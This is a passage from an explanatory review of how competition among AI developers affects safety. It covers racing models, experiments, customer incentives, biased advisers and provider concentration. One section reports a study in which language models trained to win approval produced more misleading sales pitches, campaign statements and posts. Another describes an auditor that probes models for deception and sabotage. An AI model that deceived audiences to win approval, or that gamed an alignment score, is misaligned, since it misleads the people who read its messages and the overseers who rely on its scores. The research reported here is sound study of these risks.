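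Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at nine tenths of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms would then hold back at much lower levels of danger, because they would give up less by waiting for safety.

It is hard to tell which of these situations real companies are in. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when somebody asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit both the middle range, where firms pace if they expect others to, and the worked example, where both firms would have earned more if both had been careful. The two cases differ in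 whether a company would still hold back if it could speed up without its rivals noticing.

### Models that rivals can't see

A company can speed up unnoticed if it keeps its newest models internal. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their pacing model by assuming that an AI model becomes visible, earns money and creates danger only when the company deploys it, after a fixed delay. A company that breaks the agreed pace gains ground for the whole delay before its rival can respond, and the rival can't then close the gap by racing.

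Whatever the delay, firms don't pace if the danger is low and can pace if it is high. In the middle range, they can pace only up to a maximum delay that depends heavily on the danger. With the values of α, β and g above, the discount rate from the same example and a constant rate of disaster whenever capability is ahead of safety, the formula gives a maximum delay about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6.

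Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator of frontier models, such as METR, work inside the company and report on its unreleased models. These reports would shorten the delay, whether a company volunteered them or the law required them.

Their calculation probably understates the problem, because they assume a hidden model has no use until the company releases it. Choi and colleagues note that a lab with better internal models can use them to build the next version faster. A secret lead would then grow by itself, and breaking away would be more tempting than the formula implies.

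### Learning that a rival is close

Openness can also increase risk. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states to build a dangerous military technology, in which each state can improve its performance by giving up some safety. States cut corners to win when they learn that they are close in the race, though they compete less when they learn that they are far apart.

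*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, compares the two effects and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge leaves the competitors better off on the whole. This narrows an earlier finding by Armstrong and colleagues that public information is more dangerous. The value of a short lead, which is uncertain for AI providers, therefore affects both how fast firms race and whether openness is safe.

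This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh less than it seems to, because the two papers deal with different information. Emery-Xu and colleagues ask what happens when competitors learn how capable the others are. A company that learns its rivals are close may conclude that a sprint would win. Fudenberg and Koh ask what happens when a firm learns that its rival has stopped or sped up. The firm can then respond to a sprint, which gives the rival less reason to start one.

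Public benchmarks already show AI providers how close their released models are. Providers have much less information that would show whether a rival was keeping to an agreed pace. An evaluator could confirm this without publishing the scores of the rival's unreleased models, which would reassure other providers without telling them how close they were.

### People playing the race

These models assume that firms calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

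In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. For a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

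Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had also predicted a link, in either direction, between the size of the gambles people took in a separate task and how often they played Unsafe, but found none.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. Its players chose Unsafe more often, 64.0% of the time. But they took part later and came from a different mix of countries, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics.

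The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each ends with 59 points. If one of them plays Unsafe once, that player wins outright with 110.4 points and has only a 6.7% chance of losing them when the maximum risk is 60%, or 10% when it is 90%. On average, that player ends with 103 or 99 points, far more than 59.

The clearest finding from the exploratory analysis, which looked for patterns the researchers hadn't predicted, was that people copied unsafe moves. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. The effect was less than half as large, and just short of statistical significance, in the researchers' pre-registered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout. Some of the apparent copying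 may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant when each player's first move was excluded (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play it again. Playing Unsafe also puts a player ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the habits that led to it.

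### From two players to an industry

The experiment is a poor guide to how much competition adds to risk, because participants in every group had one rival and the same prize. Measuring the effect of competition would require comparing people with and without a rival, or varying the number of rivals or the value of winning. The setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an unsafe AI model can hurt people outside the race. And the participants, strangers playing for £2, had none of the restraints that managers, lawyers, boards and a reputation to lose place on a company.

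The experiment is more useful as a test of the theory's sharp thresholds. Fernández Domingos and Han worked out the equilibria for players who always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or copy their opponent after a first move of either kind. In equilibrium, two players would choose Unsafe in every round at a maximum risk of 60% and Safe in every round at 90%. The real players chose Unsafe a little more than half the time at both risk levels. People may therefore respond to rivals much as the models assume, but without switching from Unsafe to Safe at a particular level of risk.

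The two-firm models also simplify the problem of trust. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument extends to any number of firms when everyone can see who has stopped. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it, and this continues until the last firm has no reason to go on. The argument is harder to extend when providers doubt their rivals' intentions. If a provider has four rivals and thinks each is independently 90% likely to stop, the chance that all four will stop is about 66%, and a single rival that continues still endangers everyone.

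## When customers reward safer providers

In most of the models so far, a firm that takes more care loses time or sales to its rivals. But if customers prefer the safer product, a firm can win them by being careful, and competition then raises safety. This works only if customers bear the harm from an unsafe product, can tell which product is safer, and can afford to switch.

### How the reward reaches the provider

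Suppose a travel agency wants an AI chatbot to handle 100,000 customer conversations a year. One provider's model gives badly wrong advice in 5 of every 10,000 conversations, and a rival's model does so in 2. Each mistake costs the agency $1,000 in refunds and lost business. The safer model would prevent 30 mistakes a year, so the agency would pay up to $30,000 more a year for it. The safer provider can spend some of that money on further safety work. The other provider has to improve its model, cut its price or lose the customer.

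If the agency's terms of service make travellers bear nine tenths of the cost of each mistake, the safer model saves the agency only $3,000. The model still prevents just as much harm, but the agency has little reason to pay for it.

The agency may also be unable to tell which model is safer, because a trial reveals less when mistakes are rare. If it tries each model on 1,000 conversations, it should expect 0.5 mistakes from one and 0.2 from the other, and about half the time it will see no mistakes from either. Both providers can then advertise a safe model, and the one that spent money on safety can't charge extra for it.

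Switching can cost more than it saves. If the agency has already built its booking software around the riskier model and moving would cost $40,000, switching pays for itself only after 16 months. A provider that knows this can stay somewhat less safe than its rival without losing the account. Korinek and Vipra's point that AI customers are slow to switch therefore matters for safety as well as market share.

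Even a well-informed customer who is free to switch providers will weigh safety against other benefits. If the riskier model brought in an extra $50,000 of profit a year, the agency would choose it and accept the 30 additional mistakes.

### Businesses that build on someone else's model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also uses competing travel agencies as an example. In the paper's model, several firms buy access to one provider's AI. The AI lowers their costs but also causes accidents, such as unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, for which the firms face fines or lose reputation. The provider first decides how much safety data to train on. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers.

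A firm adds safety data until the total behind its chatbot reaches

S = (βbA ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the avoidable accident cost per sale before any extra safety training, and λ is the price of a unit of data. β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases. When β = 1, doubling the data halves the avoidable cost. A is how much the firm's profit rises when its cost per sale falls.

Competition works through A. A firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Those customers add to the firm's profit, but moving them between firms adds nothing to the firms' joint profit. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximise joint profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if β is 1 and five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each firm trains on 53% more safety data than would maximise joint profit. With two firms, the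 excess is 15%.

But adding a firm doesn't always make the products safer. In the same example, each firm settles on 17% less safety data when there are five firms than when there are two. With five firms, each one sells less, so a safer chatbot saves it less money.

The provider has a weaker incentive. In the main version of the model it pays nothing for accidents, and it gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. It must split that gain with them when they negotiate the fee. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, the fee is a flat subscription, and the provider's general-purpose data is worth only the square root of its quantity in a firm's own line of business. As long as the firms still do some safety training themselves, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. The firms would all gain by paying it to collect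 more, but each negotiates alone.

If the provider does too little safety training, the firms that use its model make up the shortfall with their own, so their chatbots end up just as safe. But each firm may then pay for work that the provider could have done once. When there are enough firms, the provider may do all the safety training itself, and it can then do more or less than would maximize its joint profit with the firms.

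### Minimum safety levels in the same market

Tsoy adds two kinds of safety floor (a common rule that sets the least safety allowed) and assumes that a regulator enforces them perfectly. One kind, a floor on the firms' finished products, changes nothing if it is below the level they would choose anyway. If it is higher, the firms invest more to comply, and the provider invests at least as much as before. In a model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), by contrast, weak safety rules can backfire.

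By contrast, if firms are still adding safety training, a modest floor on the provider's model mostly moves that training from them to the provider. Their products become safer only if the floor exceeds the level they would have reached on their own. The rule is still useful because it avoids duplicated work and raises joint profit. Very strict floors of either kind reduce profits and may lead firms to give up on AI or the provider to leave the market.

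Tsoy also finds that safety is the same whether the firms or the provider pay for a given accident, because a provider that takes over part of the existing liability raises its fees to cover it. New liability usually increases safety spending, but it reduces spending if most of the added cost comes from accidents that training can't prevent, because it then mainly makes the business less profitable.

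Tsoy sketches a market with several providers, where a firm can threaten to move to a rival. The threat lowers the fee but doesn't change the amount of safety investment. The sketch has to include some switching cost, because otherwise providers would undercut each other until none earned anything from its customers. So in Tsoy's model, the pressure for safety comes from competition among the businesses that use AI, while competition among AI developers mostly affects the price.

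These results cover everyday errors, not catastrophic risk. The model assumes that accidents become less frequent in a predictable way as safety data grows, and that they are never costly enough to threaten a firm's place in the market. A travel agency can count bad answers and estimate what they cost, but it has no comparable record for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

### Rival biases that cancel out

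A model can also harm its user by serving somebody else's interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when competition protects the user even though no provider is aligned, meaning that no provider wants exactly what the user wants. Their condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' interests comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

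The user's payoff from a decision is u, and U₁ to Uₖ are the k providers' payoffs from the same decision. The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error in any situation. If the condition holds, the user's payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε lower than it would be with one perfectly aligned provider. This result needs some further assumptions, which are weakest when the user tries all the providers and then signs up with the best one.

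Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models that drug companies sponsor. Suppose there are two drugs, and each is right for half of the patients. The right drug is worth 10 points to the patient and the wrong one 4. The doctor cares only about the patient. Each model's score is the patient's points, plus 8 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug.

| | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B |
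|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs drug A and gets it | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Patient needs drug A but gets B | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Patient needs drug B and gets it | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| Patient needs drug B but gets A | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The average of the two advisers' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 4, so the condition holds exactly, with ε equal to zero.

If adviser A is the only adviser, it does best by recommending drug A to every patient, which earns it 15 points per patient instead of 14 for honest advice. The doctor averages 7 points, the same as with no adviser.

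Suppose both advisers are on the market, each recommends only its sponsor's drug, and the doctor happens to choose Adviser A. Adviser B then averages 7 points. If B gave honest advice instead, the doctor would switch to it, and B would average 14. Adviser A would also average 14, and it couldn't win the doctor back with biased advice. Both advisers would like to be biased, but each does better by giving honest advice when the doctor is using a biased rival.

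The general proof works the same way. A decision that is bad for the user is also bad for the weighted mix of the providers' interests, so at least one provider loses from it. That provider gains by offering better advice and winning the user.

If the maker of drug A sponsored both advisers, neither would have this incentive, because honest advice would earn each of them 14 and biased advice 15. A hundred advisers with the same sponsor would be no better than one, so the benefit depends on providers having different biases. Shared faults made firms' races worse in the previous section, and here a shared bias leaves no rival with a reason to correct it.

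There may also be options that no adviser gains from promoting. If some patients need exercise and no drug, nobody earns a bonus when the doctor recommends exercise. An equal mix of the two advisers' interests then favours drugs over exercise by 4 points. With the best constant, the error ε is 2, and the doctor could do up to 4 points worse than with an unbiased adviser.

### Whether the mix exists

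Collina and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by comparing single models with weighted mixes of models. An AI model with a plain prompt about common sense stood in for the user and scored 1,000 cases from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios. The researchers then created imperfect copies of this stand-in by having a model rephrase its prompt 100 times. The best weighted mix of the copies had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single copy.

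A test using MovieLens data compared 100 AI "viewers" with the average ratings that real people had given to films. The best weighted mix of viewers had 71% less error than the best single viewer when the weights had to add up to 1, and 75% less without that restriction. The weights matter, because a simple average of all 100 did worse than the best single viewer.

On OpinionQA, a set of questions from US opinion surveys, weighted mixes drawn from nine language models consistently matched individual respondents' answers better than the best single model did. The match generally improved as the mixes included more models.

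These tests support the condition more than the conclusion. The researchers chose the weights using people's known answers and checked them on other questions, but they didn't observe companies competing for users. The "providers" in MovieLens and ETHICS were prompts to an AI model, with no commercial interests. Competition did raise the user's payoff in small markets that Collina and colleagues simulated, often as soon as a second provider arrived.

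The theory also makes strong assumptions about users, who must know how useful each model is, use it in the best possible way and draw the right conclusions from its answers. This is hardest for someone who consults a model because they can't judge the matter themselves. A doctor who follows up on patients for a year might discover that an adviser is biased, but a patient who asks a chatbot for advice probably won't.

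### One shared model or one for each user

The doctor was the only user in that example. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), studies many users with different interests. It finds that the effect of competition depends on whether providers can offer each user a different model, as when a chatbot remembers past conversations.

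Suppose one provider earns 1 point when hospital X makes the right decision and 3 points when hospital Y gives up and makes none. The other provider earns 1 point when Y makes the right decision and 3 when X gives up. If each provider has to offer both hospitals the same model, any useful information reaches both. Each provider then earns 1 point if the hospitals are informed and 3 if they aren't, so both providers may offer useless models. If the providers can personalise their models, the first informs X and the second informs Y. Both hospitals get good advice, and each provider earns 1 point instead of 3.

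Collina and colleagues prove that with personalised models every user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know. The result requires that the providers' interests split into a separate part for each user, and that each user's interests be close to a weighted mix of those parts. New users with unusual interests can weaken the guarantee for existing users if everyone shares one model, but not if models are personalised.

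A shared model is safe for everyone under a stricter condition, that some providers' interests are weighted mixes of the users' interests. In tests on OpinionQA, with political groups as the users, the error for this condition was 30 to 40% larger. The guarantee also weakens when no provider gives much weight to a particular group. With one provider, it weakened by a factor of about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the provider. Adding one or two more providers cut this factor by orders of magnitude.

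Open-weight models count as shared, since everybody downloads the same one. Choi and colleagues favoured open-weight models as a way to make the market less uniform, but these models can't provide the protection that comes from personalisation. However, outsiders will find it harder to test a model that treats each user differently, and customers may depend on those tests to know which provider is safer.

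### Evidence from the market

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that commercial pressure has already made models better aligned. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, agrees that companies are racing to release new models, but says the race has also given them strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another, trying to provoke deception, sabotage, flattery or help with misuse, and a third model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, called this the first time that "we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", a score that developers can improve step by step. According to Rinehart, the scores improved markedly during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at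 xAI.

Rinehart's explanation draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought societies learn what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Each correction makes the next one easier, so stopping development would also stop the learning. Rinehart acknowledges that the improvement may not continue as models become much more capable.

The scores show that alignment improved while companies were competing, but not that competition was the reason. Researchers may have made progress for its own sake, and companies may have feared regulators or bad publicity. xAI had the same rivals and sold to much the same market, so commercial pressure evidently doesn't affect every company the same way. Developers who train towards a score can raise it without fixing problems the test misses.

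Rinehart gives no evidence that customers chose models for their alignment scores or paid more for them. The models in Tsoy and in Collina and colleagues assume that customers respond to safety, so they don't test whether customers do. On OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, closed providers took nearly all the revenue in mid-2025, but their customers may have been paying for capability rather than safety. The argument is weakest on whether business buyers pay extra for safety itself.

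### Training a model to win customers

Customers may also reward the wrong thing. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win an audience's approval and measured how this affected their honesty. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

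For each item, a model wrote two versions. Another AI model, playing 20 different people, chose between them, and the researchers trained the writing model on the version that most of the 20 preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict why the simulated people chose as they did. GPT-4o then checked new messages against the original product description, biography or article. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

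The table shows results for the second method and pairs each gain with the harm from the same training run. The figures in the abstract are paired this way only for social media. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
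|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six runs. The largest increase was for Qwen on social media, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one post, the trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the article to 80. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media.

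The sales results are less striking. Llama's increase amounts to about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 test products. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, so the added deception wasn't simply a side effect of selling more. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the pitches more appealing to people as well as to simulated shoppers. It doesn't show that people preferred the pitches because they were misleading.

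The experiment is better evidence about the effects of training for approval than about the effects of the number of competitors. During training, the two messages came from the same model, and the researchers never varied how many rivals it had. The audience also saw only the messages and couldn't check them or return a disappointing product, whereas real shoppers can write reviews and stop buying from a seller. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to markets where customers can't detect a false claim, but not to those where they soon find out.

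They fit Rinehart's account better than they first seem to, because in both cases the outcome depends on what the training rewards. A developer that trains a model to raise its alignment score gets a more honest model if dishonesty lowers the score, while a seller that trains a model on sales gets one that does whatever persuades shoppers.

### People who aren't the customer

In El and Zou's experiment, the AI provider's customers would be the seller, the candidate and the social media account. A false message doesn't necessarily hurt these customers and may benefit them. It harms the shopper, the voter and the reader, who don't choose the model. El and Zou note that the public usually bears this harm, and that the organisations responsible may have to answer for it only if a court finds them liable.

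Customers who want a less safe model pose a different problem from customers who can't judge safety. Better tests and easier switching would help a travel agency find a safer chatbot, but they would also help a dishonest seller find a more persuasive one. Someone who wants to break into other people's computers would pay more for a model with fewer safeguards.

Honest customers have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a safety measure adds $20,000 to the price of a model. It prevents expected harm of $5,000 to the business that buys the model and $100,000 to other people. The measure is worth more than five times its cost, but the business would lose $15,000 by paying for it. A rival provider that leaves it out can charge less and win the sale.

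Tsoy analyzes how harm that firms don't pay for affects the amount of safety that would be best for everyone. Such harm usually raises that amount. It doesn't always, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them, including to people who suffer accidents that no training could prevent. The harm doesn't change the firms' own choices, since it doesn't affect their profits. The same would be true of a catastrophe, which would fall mostly on people who had never bought the model.

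## The risks of depending on a few providers

Customers can reward a safer provider only if they have more than one to choose from. When much of an economy runs on two or three companies' models, it risks repeating the same errors across many businesses and losing access to the models, as Vipra and Korinek warned. An outage at one company stops many businesses at once. These companies can also raise their prices or change what they allow. A government that relies on one of them may hesitate to regulate it.

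### Why the market may concentrate

Korinek and Vipra attribute the tendency towards fewer providers mainly to fixed costs. Training a frontier model is very expensive, while answering one more customer's question is cheap, so a provider with more customers can spread the training cost over more of them. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and say that such spending had roughly tripled every year.

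A growing market can offset rising training costs. Suppose providers together earn 100 a year after running costs, and each has to spend 10 a year on training. The market can then support at most ten providers. If training costs triple every year while earnings only double, there is room for six providers after one year, four after two and two after three. If earnings also triple, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra don't predict whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

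A provider's lead can also reinforce itself. Users generate data that helps improve a model, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this is the main source of better quality, and a lagging firm can catch up if extra data quickly loses its value. They see more danger in the self-reinforcing lead that comes from having better internal models, which Choi and colleagues also describe. This "intelligence feedback loop" could end in a monopoly, unless each advance becomes so much harder than the last that the lead stops growing.

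The other route is vertical integration, in which a company that controls chips, cloud computing or data merges with a model developer or signs an exclusive contract with one. The company could then deny rivals those inputs, or favour its own model in the office software it sells. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was also developing competing models. Integration also has benefits, since a single firm adds one profit margin where two firms would each add their own, and it can control quality better.

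### Market shares and switching

At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI models. Microsoft received another 30% through products built on OpenAI's models, so about 69% of the market depended on one family of models. Google had 7%. By 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had a combined 80% of the market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring businesses that use AI agents. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that the market has moved from depending on one company to depending on three.

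New providers can still reach the frontier if they have enough money. Korinek and Vipra point to xAI, which had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Businesses seem better prepared than consumers to switch providers. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep "hot backups", which are models from other providers that are ready to take over. If so, the usual worry about lock-in is overstated for these developers, at least for short interruptions. Korinek and Vipra suggest making switching even easier through common technical standards for connecting to models and services that offer several providers' models for one flat fee.

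### Five providers and two kinds of harm

Whether extra providers make people safer depends on what happens when one of them fails. Suppose each provider has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and failures in the same year count as simultaneous.

| | At least one fails | All fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 1% | 1% |
| Five independent providers | 4.9% | One in ten billion |
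| Five providers, with half of each one's risk shared | About 3% | About 0.5% |

If five providers each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

In the last row, half of each provider's risk comes from a shared fault, such as an error in training data that all five used. The shared fault causes all five to fail in 0.5% of years, and each provider also has a 0.5% annual risk of its own. With six independent faults possible, the chance of at least one failure in a given year is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%.

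A hospital that uses AI to sort incoming messages needs one working model. If each provider has a 1% chance of failing, having five independent providers instead of one nearly eliminates the hospital's risk of being left without a working model, provided it can switch between them. If it can't switch, its risk is still 1%.

But a biological weapon made with one model's help harms people even if the other four models refused to help. In this case, the chance of harm rises from 1% with one provider to 4.9% with five.

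Shared faults make it less likely that at least one provider will fail, because failures that would have happened separately now coincide. But they also remove most of the protection that substitutes offer. With ten providers, the chance of at least one failure is 5.4%, and adding more providers can't bring the chance that all fail below 0.5%. Shared faults can also encourage firms to release models too early, as they do in Choi and colleagues' model.

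All these figures assume that each provider's own risk stays at 1% as the number of providers grows. The racing models suggest that it would rise. If competition among five providers doubled each one's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one failure would be 9.6%, while the chance of all five failing independently would still be negligible. If competition for customers or a safety floor lowered the risk instead, each of the five would have to reach 0.2% for the chance of at least one failure to be as low as with one provider at 1%.

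### How alike the models are

The evidence suggests that models share many faults, though it comes mostly from test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. On a harder set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

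More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

In one simulation, 20 employers each chose a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had ranked them at random. Some of that gap is legitimate, since all 20 employers were filling the same job and some applicants suited it less well.

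Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times the rate predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. A system that picks one of the models' answers can't be right on those problems, just as a backup can't help with the 0.5% shared fault in the example. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

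Using models from different providers makes their errors somewhat more independent, but not much. Among 15 models that Chen tested on a mix of subjects, the correlation between errors was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents. Two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. The link between failures was weakest in a pairing of different companies' models, but even there the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

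*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, explains why coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. Developers train on overlapping public text, adapt the same base models and use the same tests. The paper cites an experiment in which combining models made code more reliable, but by less than half as much as it would have if the models were independent.

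### Hard questions and shared flaws

Two models may both get a question wrong simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the extra similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models became slightly less alike than chance would predict.

But this correction can also hide real similarity, because the researchers infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they found almost no extra similarity, because a flaw common to all of them looked like a hard question. The similarity appeared once they added other companies' models. They conclude that the data can't settle which explanation is right.

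The explanation makes little difference to a customer who needs a substitute, because both models fail either way. It matters for the remedy, because supporting developers who build models differently would reduce shared flaws but wouldn't make hard questions easier. None of these studies measures serious failures, so they support the idea that part of the risk is shared, but they don't show that half of it is.

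### Many products on one model

Products from different sellers often depend on the same model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 published models back to their origins and found that 90.1% descend from 161 root models, an average of about 600 descendants per root.

A company can therefore buy from several vendors and still depend on one model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes the effect on insurers. If several of them use the same model to estimate storm losses, an error in the model affects all their calculations at once, and a change to it may lead them all to revise their reserves at the same time. But when the provider fixes the error, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits.

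Users of a common model don't have to behave identically. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that use the same algorithm to find promising compounds. They wouldn't all pursue the top-ranked compound, because only one company can patent it. But this applies only when companies gain from being different. An insurer gains nothing from using a different estimate of a storm unless the estimate is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that programmers' own choices remain varied, while the choices they leave to the model settle on common defaults. A shared flaw is therefore most likely to spread through decisions that users leave to the model.

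### Outages

Outages are the most frequent and least serious risk of depending on a few providers. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT Down For Thousands As Outage Also Hits Claude And Grok* cites a tracking service that logged 192 ChatGPT incidents between October 2025 and early September 2026, or about four a week. Many affected only some users or features, but one in August 2026 halted automated workflows for users around the world, according to The Standard's *ChatGPT restores service after login and loading outage*.

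Rival services sometimes fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds them up, took ChatGPT offline and made Claude unstable, as Exame's *Claude fora do ar?* (2025) reported that morning. A business that used one as a backup for the other would have had trouble with both. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, xAI's chatbot, all had problems at about the same time, although they run on largely separate systems. Nobody gave a common cause, and since ChatGPT was having four incidents a week, the overlap may have been a coincidence.

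Substitute providers also need enough spare capacity to take on the extra work. On 12 November 2026, a fault in Microsoft's email service spread to other Microsoft 365 products and lasted more than 12 hours. *Friday the 13th delivers tech horror show* (Mawson, 2026) reports that Microsoft had redirected traffic away from failed servers, and that the extra load overwhelmed the ones still running. The same could happen between companies. If one of five equal-sized AI providers in a market goes down, each of the other four has to handle 25% more traffic to replace it.

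The Microsoft outage also broke the connections that let ChatGPT and Claude read users' Microsoft mail and calendars. The next day, Claude had two outages, each lasting at least two hours. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* notes that Anthropic hasn't attributed them to Microsoft.

### What financial regulators have done

Banks have long had to plan for the failure of a supplier. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026), a bank that uses a single AI provider relies on that provider's uptime, prices, acceptable-use rules and model retirement dates. The paper recommends that a bank choose a fallback for each use in advance by finding the next-best model from a different company and working out how much performance it would lose by switching.

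A bank can choose a fallback model, but it can't see which fallbacks other banks have chosen. If every bank ranks models on similar tests, many will choose the same fallback and turn to it on the same day. Only someone who can see the whole sector could notice the problem beforehand.

According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has identified reliance on a few outside suppliers of AI models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. An AI Consortium that the Bank set up in 2025 has made this reliance one of its main areas of work.

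The UK also has a Critical Third Parties regime, which lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could threaten financial stability so that regulators can oversee them directly. Banks' AI systems depend most on the major AI and cloud providers, but in July 2026 *The AI Resilience Gap* still described the designation of these companies as "anticipated".

### Power over customers and governments

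A provider can harm its customers without any technical failure. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI gave a few companies, including Duolingo and Morgan Stanley, early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage. They suggest borrowing from public utility law, which requires suppliers to treat similar customers alike. A provider can also change many businesses' risks at once by retiring a model, because each business has tested its product with the old one.

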